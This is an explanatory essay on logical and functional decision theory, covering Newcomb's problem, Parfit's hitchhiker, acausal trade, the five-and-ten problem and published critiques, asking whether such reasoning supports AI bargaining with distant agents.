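# Logical decision theory and the difficulty of applying it to AI bargaining with distant agents

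## How logical decision theory chooses

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories on which an agent should choose as if it settled the output of its own decision procedure, wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did most of the work on it, drawing on ideas of the computer engineer Wei Dai. It began as an answer to old puzzles about prediction and cooperation. More recently, people have used it in arguments about misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose goals give no weight to human welfare. Some argue that such an AI might spare humanity because of a deal with someone it can never meet, whether humans in the future, another civilisation, or whoever might be simulating it.

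LDT is a theory of how to get the most of whatever one wants, with an unusual view of what depends on a choice. That view sometimes leads to cooperation and sometimes to outright betrayal, so LDT is not, as people often assume, a theory of why rational agents cooperate.

### Newcomb's problem

LDT and its rivals all start from expected utility. For each possible act, the agent multiplies the value (utility) of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. It then chooses the act with the highest total. For example, a ticket with a 10% chance of winning $50 is worth $5, if each dollar matters as much as the last. The theories disagree about what the probability of an outcome given an act means, and therefore about which probability to use.

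*Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, a guide on the explanatory website Arbital, illustrates the ambiguity with the murder of John F. Kennedy. "If Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, since Kennedy died of gunshot wounds. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a conspiracy theory. To evaluate the first sentence, we suppose we have learned that Oswald was innocent and ask what else must be true given the known facts. To evaluate the second, we imagine changing one past event and work out what would have followed.

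Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the first kind of "if". The agent chooses the act that would be the best news, counting everything the act is evidence for. Causal decision theory (CDT), the academic standard, uses the second kind. The agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The two theories usually agree. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the famous exception.

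An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a good record has already fixed the contents of the opaque box. It put in the million if it expected her to one-box and nothing if it expected her to two-box.

A CDT agent takes both boxes, because nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque one. If q is the chance that it is full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any value of q. But a competent predictor can follow the same reasoning, so she will almost always find the opaque box empty.

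An EDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind. Her choice is evidence about the prediction, so she uses a different chance for each act. Let p be the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth a certain $1,000, plus the million in those cases where the predictor got her wrong. One-boxing is therefore better when

p × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000,000

which rearranges to 2,000,000 × p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin will do. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), set the accuracy at 99%, which makes one-boxing worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

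EDT agents can be exploited for money, even though EDT has looked best so far. Suppose that a homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It may then send her a letter explaining that she is reading it only because either the house is clean and she will pay the sender $1,000, or the house has termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that the house is clean, so an EDT agent pays.

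But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites. If t is the chance of an infestation, a homeowner disposed to pay loses t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000 on average, and one disposed to refuse loses t × $1,000,000. The homeowner disposed to pay loses an extra $1,000 whenever her house is sound. Both CDT and LDT agents therefore refuse. Yet LDT agents take one box in Newcomb's problem, so they must treat the predictor's million differently from the termites.

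### Logical dependence and the rule

Two events are logically dependent when both depend on the output of the same computation and neither causes the other. Yudkowsky, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), gave the example of a calculator on Mars and a calculator on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Somebody who sees 56,088 on the Mars display knows at once what the Venus display shows, though no signal has passed between the planets. Knowing exactly how both machines started out would not have helped, because the observer still lacked the answer to the multiplication, which determines both displays. (Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "subjunctive dependence", which also covers ordinary causal dependence.) If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, that is only a coincidence, because buying a green one for Paris would have left the one in Tokyo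 pink.

A good predictor is like the second calculator. To predict the agent's choice, it has to model how she decides, whether in software, on paper or in its head, and see what the model outputs. Her choice and its prediction are then results of the same calculation. Whether there are termites does not depend on any such calculation.

Functional decision theory (FDT), the version of LDT that Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, makes a rule of this. It is easiest to read next to the other two. In each case the agent picks the act a that makes the expression largest:

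- EDT: E[ V | Act = a, Obs = x ]
- CDT: E[ V | do(Act = a), Obs = x ]
- FDT: E[ V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a) ]

Written out in full, the last of these is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a in A of E[ V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a) ]

V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value under P, the agent's probabilities. A is the set of acts open to her, and "argmax" picks the act in A that gives the highest value. Obs stands for her observations, and x is what she has actually observed. G is a graph whose nodes and arrows show what depends on what. The operator "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one node to a chosen value, ignoring whatever would normally determine it, and then recalculates only the nodes that its arrows lead to.

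The quotation marks (underlines in the original) distinguish a name from the thing it names. FDT(P, G, x) is the act the calculation outputs, while the same expression in quotation marks is a node in the agent's model of the world that stands for the output of the calculation she is still carrying out. She can include this node without knowing its value, just as a student can write x before solving an equation.

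In Newcomb's problem, this node is at the top of the graph. One arrow runs from it to the agent's act. Another runs to the prediction, and from there to the contents of the opaque box. The act and the contents together determine the payoff. To assess one-boxing, the agent sets the top node to "one-box" and follows both arrows. She takes one box, and with 99% probability the predictor foresaw this and the box is full, so her expected payoff is $990,000. Setting the node to "two-box" gives an expected payoff of $11,000, so she takes one box. A CDT agent can use almost the same diagram, but she intervenes on the act itself. This removes the act's links to everything above it and leaves the prediction unchanged. For the termite letter, the graph has no arrow from the top node to the termites, so an FDT agent keeps her $1,000.

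Her reasoning does not require causes to act backwards in time. In *notes on can you control the past*, Soares denies that he personally controls the past. He says that the box is full because the algorithm one-boxes, and that he is a person running one instance of that algorithm, while the predictor examined another instance.

Defenders of CDT have had a reply to this for decades. The philosopher James Joyce illustrates it with a character named Rachel, who takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Rachel admits that she would have been better off as the sort of person who refuses the $1,000. But she argues that, given the sort of person she is, the $1 million was never available to her, so taking the $1,000 was the best she could do. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* answers that Rachel's "type" is just the output of her reasoning, which she is still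 carrying out when she chooses. The problem would be rigged if the predictor paid only people who choose alphabetically, or punished agents for using CDT, but this predictor responds to what she decides, whatever her reasons.

I doubt that either side can refute the other using premises both accept, because each judges the choice by its own way of imagining the alternatives.

Neither can appeal to "dominance" (two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the box holds) without first deciding whether to hold the prediction fixed while the act varies, which is the point in dispute.

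Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their rule's reliance on a given graph, G, is a weakness. Nobody has a general method for drawing G because nobody has a satisfactory theory of logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be true if a computation had a different output from its actual one. Whoever writes a puzzle can supply the arrows, but someone who claims that an AI's behaviour depends on a civilisation in another galaxy has to argue for each arrow.

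### A hitchhiker and a twin

Newcomb's predictor gives away money for no stated reason, but the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is simply selfish. He finds an agent dying in the desert and offers her a lift to the city if she will pay him $1,000 on arrival. He cannot enforce the promise, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she means it. She values her life at $1,000,000.

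A CDT agent has nothing to gain by paying once she is in the city. An EDT agent also refuses, because she already knows that she is safe, and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. Both agents can foresee this in the desert, so neither can sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there.

In the city, an FDT agent chooses by setting the node that represents her decision procedure's output in that situation. The driver's judgement in the desert depended on that node. If the output is "pay", he rescues her with 99% probability and she keeps her life minus the fare, for an expected value of 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010. If the output is "refuse", she survives only if he misjudges her, and the expected value is $10,000. She therefore pays, even though he has already rescued her.

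This is odder than one-boxing because of how she treats the observation x. CDT and EDT agents use what they see to rule out possibilities, so once they are in the city they ignore the worlds in which they died. An FDT agent uses the observation only to find out which node she is setting. This way of choosing is called "updateless" because the agent picks the policy that looked best before she learned certain facts and keeps to it afterwards. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe FDT as CDT with two changes. The agent chooses a policy instead of a single act, and she counts logical consequences as well as physical ones. They find that updatelessness makes the FDT agent leave the $1,000 in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, which Yudkowsky and Soares show is equivalent to the hitchhiker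 problem. An updateless CDT agent would also leave it.

Critics object most strongly to the theory's answer in this case. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that an agent who can see the million is rational to take both boxes, since that guarantees $1,000 more. He grants that nearly everyone who takes both boxes will have found only $1,000. In his reading, Yudkowsky and Soares have changed the standard of rationality, so that a pattern of behaviour counts as rational if having it is good for the agent.

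Updatelessness can also require an agent to pay when she gets nothing in return. In the "counterfactual mugging", which Vladimir Nesov introduced in March 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on heads. Once she has seen heads, paying only loses her money. But before the toss, the policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads.

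The second of MacDermott and colleagues' changes, the logical consequences, comes into its own in the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two bank robbers in separate cells, each facing a year in prison. Either can betray the other ("defect"), which takes a year off the traitor's sentence and adds two to the partner's, or stay silent ("cooperate"). Counting utility as three minus the years served gives these payoffs, with the agent's own first:

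| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent, and both know it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes how a CDT agent reasons about this twin. She assigns a fixed probability p to the twin cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 2p and defection 2p + 1, so she defects. The twin does the same, and each gets 1. An LDT agent models both acts as the output of a single node, which represents their shared decision procedure. She ignores the two outcomes in which the players act differently, because the same procedure cannot produce different outputs from the same input. She cooperates because setting the node to "cooperate" yields 2 and setting it to "defect" yields only 1, and she would do so even if she did not care about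 her twin at all.

Few people will ever meet an exact copy of themselves, but an AI might, since others can duplicate or inspect its code, as MacDermott and colleagues point out. Cooperation can be the better choice even when the copy is inexact. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who matches the agent's act 90% of the time. On the payoffs above, cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. If m is the chance of a match, cooperation is better when 2m > m + 3(1 − m), that is, when m is above 75%. This threshold depends on the stakes. It was only 50.05% in Newcomb's problem, because a million is so much more than a thousand. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also goes beyond perfect twins and considers learning agents that share only some subroutines and can expect to behave alike in similar situations.

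### When nothing depends on the choice

Soares describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor's little sister, Omicron, puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other, whatever she expects the agent to do. An LDT agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. The boxes and the choice look the same as in the original problem, but here the amount of money in the boxes doesn't depend on the agent's decision procedure.

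Newcomb's problem shows how strongly the million's presence must depend on the agent's decision for one-boxing to be the better choice. Let f₁ be the chance that the million is there if the agent's procedure outputs "one-box", and f₂ the chance if it outputs "two-box". One-boxing is better when (f₁ − f₂) × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, so the gap between the two chances must be more than 0.001. A predictor that is right 50.05% of the time is exactly at that threshold. For Omicron, both chances are 1, so the gap is zero even though the million is certain. A benefactor who pays regardless of the agent's decision gives the agent no reason to do anything in return.

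The matching case in the prisoner's dilemma is a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. An LDT agent playing against it defects and gets a payoff of 3, because the rock counts as cooperating whatever the agent does.

An agent's treatment of rocks may, however, affect how other opponents treat her. Suppose that 10% of the opponents she might face are rocks. The other 90% can predict her, and they cooperate only with those who cooperate both with them and with rocks. If she cooperates with everybody, including rocks, she gets 2 in every game. If she exploits rocks, she gets 3 against each rock and 1 against everybody else, or 1.2 on average. On these payoffs, cooperating with rocks is better as long as they make up less than half of the population. This reason for cooperating with rocks depends on a great many opponents having a specific policy, and anyone who relies on it has to explain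 why such opponents would exist.

Most real opponents are neither rocks nor twins. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where neither player knows much about how the other decides, CDT is right that both should defect. Defecting could be consistent with LDT in many such games, because a stranger's decision may depend very little on the agent's. Even two LDT agents can defect against each other, because, as Arbital's guide for computer scientists notes, one may be sure that the other follows LDT but unsure whether the other knows that she does too.

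### Where the theory came from

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "superrationality" in the 1980s for reasoning in which each player expects the others, who reason the same way, to reach the same answer. In one of his games, described in LessWrong's *acausal trade* entry, twenty players who cannot communicate may each ask for a billion dollars, but a player gets the money only if nobody else asks. The superrational policy is for each player to ask with a probability of one in twenty, which gives about a 38% chance that somebody collects. The computer scientist Gary Drescher developed the idea for agents similar enough to infer one another's behaviour from their own.

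In 2009 the discussion moved to LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had founded that February. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) asked the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm's output has consequences in every program that calls it or calls something logically equivalent to it, and the AI should choose the output whose consequences it likes best across all those programs. This became updateless decision theory. Yudkowsky replied within days with an outline of his "timeless decision theory", which he summarized as "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". FDT followed in 2017 and combines the two, since in its preferred form the agent chooses a whole policy, a plan for every possible observation.

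Writers use the terms LDT and FDT in different ways. Arbital's *Logical decision theories* uses LDT for the whole family, which includes the variant FDT and a branch for programs that prove facts about each other. Soares uses FDT for the current formulation and reserves LDT for the correct and complete theory, which does not exist yet. In practice, writers use "an LDT agent" to mean one that does what FDT recommends in cases where the graph is clear.

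### Trade without contact

The twin in the other cell is already out of reach, and the argument for cooperating with her would be the same if she were in another galaxy. A distant agent is one that cannot exchange signals or goods with the agent who is deciding. It might live in the far future, so far away that light will never cross the gap, in another universe, or in another branch of the quantum "many worlds", if those exist.

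Acausal trade is an exchange in which two sides have no contact, but each acts for the other's benefit because it predicts that the other will do the same. EA Forum's *Acausal trade* entry calls it "a speculative form of cooperation", and there is no confirmed instance of it. It is more demanding than the twin's dilemma because the two sides may have different goals and ways of thinking, and may have no direct evidence that the other exists.

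In LessWrong's example, one agent, T, needs time for the things it values, and another, S, needs space. T is in a region with plenty of space, and S is in one with plenty of time. Suppose each can make either 1 unit of what it wants or 5 units of what the other wants. Each gets 1 if both work for themselves and 5 if both work for each other. But T would do best if S worked for T while T worked for itself, which would give T 6, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody can enforce cooperation.

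Working for S uses 1 unit of T's resources. T's expected gain is 5 units multiplied by the amount its policy raises the probability that S works for T, so the trade is worth making if that increase is more than 0.2. If S would help whatever T's policy was, or would never help, the increase is zero and T should keep its resources. Uncertainty about whether S exists reduces the increase proportionally. If S would mirror T perfectly but has only a 10% chance of existing, the increase is 0.1 and T's expected gain is 0.5 units, less than the 1 unit it would use.

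If S can reliably predict T, then T can't gain by counting on S's help and then keeping everything, because S would foresee the cheating and not help. The driver would likewise refuse a ride to a hitchhiker he predicted wouldn't pay. No court or reputation enforces the bargain, so it depends entirely on each side predicting the other well. LessWrong's entry adds that the weaker side must be able to do something that is worth the stronger side's while.

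## An agent that reasons about its own choice between $5 and $10

The logical counterfactuals that FDT relies on cause problems even when no agent is predicting another. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a sensible-looking program that takes the $5.

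### A valid proof that costs $5

The agent is a program, and so is its "universe", which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent has access to the source code of both. It spends a fixed amount of time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the $5 it gets x dollars, and if it takes the $10 it gets y dollars", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

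If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10.

The problem comes from the meaning of "if" in formal logic. "If A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. When A is false, the statement is true whatever B is, and logicians call it vacuously true. "If Paris is in Peru, the moon is made of cheese" is true in this sense. So if the agent will take the $5, the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is vacuously true.

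Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". Suppose that P has a proof. Then:

1. Given enough time, the agent's search finds the proof.
2. Since $5 is more than nothing, the agent takes the $5.
3. It receives $5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is vacuously true.

A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can establish this by reading its own code. So far, though, the proof is only a supposition. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, turns it into a real one. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. With □ standing for "there is a proof that", this is

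□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. Here the agent's code guarantees that the system can prove this conditional for P, so P has a proof, the search finds it, and the agent takes the $5.

P is true, its proof is valid, and thinking longer would not help. The agent's mistake is using P to decide what to do, since the part about the $10 is true only because the agent won't take it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, or a spurious counterfactual when the agent doesn't work with proofs.

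The example is admittedly slightly rigged, since the program takes the $5 on finding a proof and the $10 by default. A fairer program would search for any proof of what both acts pay, starting with the shortest, and take the bill with the higher proven payoff. It would take the $10 here because the genuine proof, which works out what the universe pays, is very short. Replacing the universe with one that pays the same amounts but is much harder to analyse would make the genuine proof long. The spurious proof would stay short because it skips the analysis.

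Soares and Fallenstein found the opposite error in a program that looks for the policy with the best provable outcome. Suppose it evaluates a second program that can choose High, Med or Low for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but is hard-wired to choose Low. Since the second program provably never chooses Med, "if it chooses Med, it gets 3" is vacuously true, and the first program may recommend Med. The first program doesn't make this mistake about its own choice, because if it could prove that it would never choose some policy, it would immediately choose that policy, which is a contradiction. So a method can work for an agent's own options and still fail when the agent evaluates what would have happened if another agent had chosen differently.

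### Uncertainty and experiments do not cure it

An agent could use probabilities instead of proofs. But if it is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any outcome given that it does is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If it has a little doubt about its own hardware, it can calculate the probability, but the answer may still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster because it would be insane if it did so. If it always goes left for this reason, its choice isn't based on anything it has learned about the right-hand path.

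*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes the same flaw in an agent that takes its probabilities from a market of simulated traders. If this agent faced the choice between the two bills, a trader could bet heavily that taking the $10 would turn out badly. The bet would be void unless the agent took the $10, and the bet itself would discourage the agent from taking it. The trader would therefore lose nothing and could make the same bet next time.

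Forcing the agent to try each act occasionally, at moments it cannot foresee, solves the simple problem because the agent learns that the $10 bill is worth $10. Demski and Garrabrant show how this approach can fail, using the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. Stealing at a random moment might benefit the applicant, since the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but a settled policy of stealing would keep the applicant from being hired. Trade with a distant agent likewise depends on acts the other side can predict, and these experiments measure only the value of unpredictable ones.

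### What else changes with the output

FDT gets the $10. It sets the output of the agent's procedure to "take the $10" and follows the graph's arrow from that output to the money, so it never relies on a conditional that is true only because its "if" clause is false. But this moves the difficulty to drawing the graph. Someone has to supply that arrow and, in a harder case, say which other facts change when we suppose that a function has a different output.

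Schwarz doubts that anyone can explain how FDT should reason about a choice it doesn't make. Mathematicians often suppose something false to refute it, such as that there is a largest prime, and by their rules a false supposition implies everything. If FDT in fact one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, supposing that it two-boxes would then imply that the opaque box is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. An agent could block these inferences, but if it stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing something they refute, it no longer has coherent probabilities, and FDT needs probabilities to calculate expected values.

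He also asks whether supposing that FDT gives a different answer to one problem changes its answers to other problems. If those answers can change too, an agent might choose an act in one situation because of the benefits of a different act in another.

The philosopher William MacAskill raises a similar worry in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He tries to imagine the nearest world in which 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Since the laws of physics rely on mathematics, he pictures a world without atoms, and so without anything of value. Yudkowsky and Soares obviously want the agent to imagine something much less drastic, but until they say what that is, he considers FDT a "promissory note" and not yet a theory.

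Defenders of FDT concede much of this. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Abram Demski says that FDT was meant as an umbrella term and was left partly vague on purpose. He adds that EDT also has serious problems when the agent is a program that can prove things about its own actions. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar point about CDT, which treats an act as a single node even though a great many transistors or neurons produce it. These criticisms of the rival theories are fair, but they don't help anyone draw the arrows in FDT's graphs.

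Schwarz suggests that, instead of imagining false arithmetic, the agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", an ordinary claim that might be true. The agent would still have to decide who else is of the same kind.

### Two calculators and the same sum

Suppose the calculator on Mars multiplies 123 by 456 digit by digit, as children learn at school, and the one on Venus adds up 456 copies of 123. Both display 56,088. They compute the same function if that means giving the same answers to the same questions, but not if it means going through the same steps.

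FDT's recommendation can depend on which meaning we choose. If we suppose that 123 × 456 is 56,089, we should expect both displays to change, but if we suppose only that the digit-by-digit program outputs 56,089, the other display can stay the same. Similarly, an agent who asks "what if my procedure output 'cooperate'?" may be supposing something about her own way of thinking, which few distant minds are likely to share, or about the right answer to her question, which any competent mind might work out. The second supposition makes her influence appear far greater, but the FDT formula doesn't specify which to use.

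Finding the copies is also hard. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm if the code were written in another programming language or deliberately scrambled. Even a perfect detector of copies would miss an opponent that depends on the agent's algorithm without being a copy of it, such as one that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise.

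In MacAskill's example, a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever a familiar one shows none, and no sign where the familiar one shows a minus. The two calculators compute the same thing if the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, but different things if the sign means what it means to us. MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs until someone interprets its inputs and outputs. FDT's advice would then depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

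The minus sign alone seems a weak objection, because anyone who knows how the two displays are related can work out one from the other, whatever we call the algorithms. MacAskill's more serious point is that it is too easy to interpret a physical process as running a given algorithm. If we have enough freedom in how we match physical states to steps of a computation, some part of the US economy might count as running the agent's algorithm. Supposing that the algorithm had a different output would then mean supposing that the economy was different too. He acknowledges that philosophers are working on when two processes perform the same computation, but on most of their accounts, one process can still run many algorithms at once.

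Most predictors don't run the agent's algorithm anyway. MacAskill imagines one who has noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and who predicts only from where the agent comes from. On the most natural reading, FDT treats the link between choice and prediction as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Demski suggested that defenders of FDT could accept two-boxing in this case. MacAskill replies that this would remove much of the reason for adopting FDT, since the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

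He also objects that FDT must change its advice abruptly somewhere between a crude statistical process and a full simulation. This would be less strange if dependence came in degrees. The advantage of one-boxing would then shrink smoothly as the predictor became cruder, and the advice would switch when that advantage reached zero. But this answer requires measuring the degree of dependence, and nobody has a way to do that.

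### Judging acts or policies

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT accepts all of its counterfactuals. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her and put the bomb in Left only if it expected her to take Right. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note telling her that it had predicted Right. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

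Under FDT, she should take Left. Before the prediction is made, a policy of taking Left carries a one in 10²⁴ chance of a horrible death, while a policy of taking Right almost certainly costs $100. Left is the better policy unless avoiding that death is worth more than $10²⁶ to her. But she can see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks any decision theory should respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows for certain what each act will bring should choose the act with the best outcome.

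Demski answers that a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a policy by how well it does across everything that could have happened. Almost no agent whose policy is to take Left will ever see the bomb. Another comment on the essay points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty box, a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake, and even an updateless agent takes Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) closes this loophole by having the predictor ask what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, and FDT still recommends Left.

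However, Guaranteed Payoffs isn't neutral between FDT and its rivals. Parfit's hitchhiker also knows exactly what each act will bring once she reaches the city, so anyone who accepts the principle has to say she should keep the $1,000, while FDT says she should pay. The bomb makes the drawback of FDT's view much more vivid, but the disagreement is the same in both cases.

In a case from Schwarz, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A commenter replied that if every ancestor faced exactly this choice, the story has no consistent beginning. Schwarz answered that he meant only that the father's choice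 was probably the same, and that he would judge a theory by how well it does in each situation, however that situation arose.

MacAskill thinks the two sides may be answering different questions. A chess player wins by checkmating the king, but she plays better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, CDT can be a standard for judging acts even if someone who follows a different procedure does better in life. He proposes applying CDT to everything, including character. Defecting against another player may then be the right act, even if it is best to be the sort of person who cooperates.

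Soares and Fallenstein had already shown a limit to this. A CDT agent that is about to be copied, and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy, has good reason to rewrite itself as a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change. If the copying has already happened, the agent sees no benefit in rewriting itself, because nothing it does now affects the copy. By CDT's standards, then, becoming a better sort of agent is worthwhile only if the improvement has effects. We can't affect a distant agent's prediction of us, so MacAskill's proposal doesn't support trading with that agent.

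### No theory wins every fair problem

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT agents end up with more of what they want. They restrict this claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma. The argument needs some restriction because FDT agents would do worse if, for example, people killed them for using FDT. MacAskill objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never define "fair" precisely. Schwarz adds that the meaning of "depends" is disputed. A defender of CDT can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the payoff depends on what is already in the box.

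*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) constructs, for any decision theory X, a problem in which following X doesn't guarantee the best result. An agent may take one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if X permits taking it and holds $2,000 if X forbids taking it, and the agent knows this. If X recommends the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If X recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If X permits either, the opaque box is empty, so someone who always takes the transparent box gets $1,000, while a follower of X may take the opaque box and get nothing.

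This is hard to dismiss as unfair, because whoever fills the boxes needs to know what X recommends but nothing about the person choosing, and everyone who chooses the same box gets the same money. Skalse suggests that a defender might deny that the two agents face the same problem. A follower of X who knows that she follows it has different beliefs from an outsider about how her act is related to the contents. In LDT's terms, the contents depend on her procedure, while for an outsider they are a fixed sum. That seems a reasonable answer, but Skalse points out that followers of different theories would then often face different Newcomb's problems too, so the fact that one-boxers leave richer would no longer show that their theory is better.

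### Formal work from 2023 to 2026

MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs, which give the agent's policy its own node, to define six decision theories in a common notation. They also ask how an agent could learn the probabilities that each theory needs. For EDT, it can watch similar agents and record what happens to them. For CDT, it can assign acts at random in an experiment, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignments. For FDT, it needs to know what would happen if a logical fact were different, and MacDermott and colleagues know of no way to find out, even in principle. As a substitute they suggest updateless EDT, which needs only observed associations. They think it differs from FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined.

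Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses structural equations, a standard statistical tool in which each variable is a function of its causes plus random factors. He makes the agent's decision theory one of the variables and asks which theory a policymaker should spread through a population, perhaps by education, to make people best off on average. In Newcomb's problem, CDT does better than EDT if imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the chance that the predictor expects two-boxing by less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual sums.

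That is the same threshold as for the gap f₁ − f₂ in the last section, but Sjölander's Δ measures ordinary causation, such as the effect of someone's decision theory on her eye movements, which a predictor might notice. Nothing we teach people on Earth affects a mind in another galaxy, so Δ would be zero there. Sjölander leaves interactions between agents to future work.

In *When to take one box, when to take two*, Radford Neal asks how anyone could build the predictor. A predictor who sorts people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, but Neal argues that the rational choice is still to take both boxes. He thinks that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the participant can't tell whether she is the simulated one, whose choice causes the predictor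 to fill the box or leave it empty. If she thinks the odds are even and cares how much the real participant receives, one-boxing gains $500,000 on average and costs $500, so CDT recommends it without any logical counterfactuals. The argument does not extend to a mind that reasons about us only in outline, because such a mind is more like the predictor who uses categories.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a working agent. Infra-Bayesian agents can hold a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities among them, and they choose the policy whose worst case is best. In this version of Newcomb's problem the boxes hold $1 and up to $10. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, its expected payoff is

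10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

This increases with p when α is above 0.55, and the agent did switch to one-boxing at that point. But its programmers had given it the payoffs, the accuracy and the rule linking the prediction to its policy, so, as Aryal and colleagues note, it had nothing to learn in this setting. They showed that an agent can act well on a known dependence, which is a different task from discovering one.

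### Estimating dependence on a distant mind

None of this work provides a way to measure how much a distant mind's choice depends on ours. Demski and Garrabrant report the idea that an agent should treat exact copies as fully under its "logical control", with control falling off sharply as similarity decreases, but they don't explain how it falls. Any estimate for a mind that only partly resembles ours is therefore a judgement, and whoever makes it should state what they are supposing. Supposing that one particular brain or program reached a different answer may change almost nothing elsewhere, while supposing that all careful reasoners did could change a great deal.

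Similar behaviour by itself is weak evidence that one agent's decision depends on another's. Two civilisations might both keep their promises because evolution favoured it on both planets, just as Scots might tend to one-box because of how they grew up. Under FDT, this similarity gives neither civilisation a reason to think that breaking a promise would make the other break one too.

In the earlier trade between T and S, T gained only if its policy raised the chance of S's help by more than 0.2. One person might reasonably put the increase at 0.5 and another at 0.01. They could agree on every physical fact and on how S thinks, and still have no agreed method for deciding who was right.

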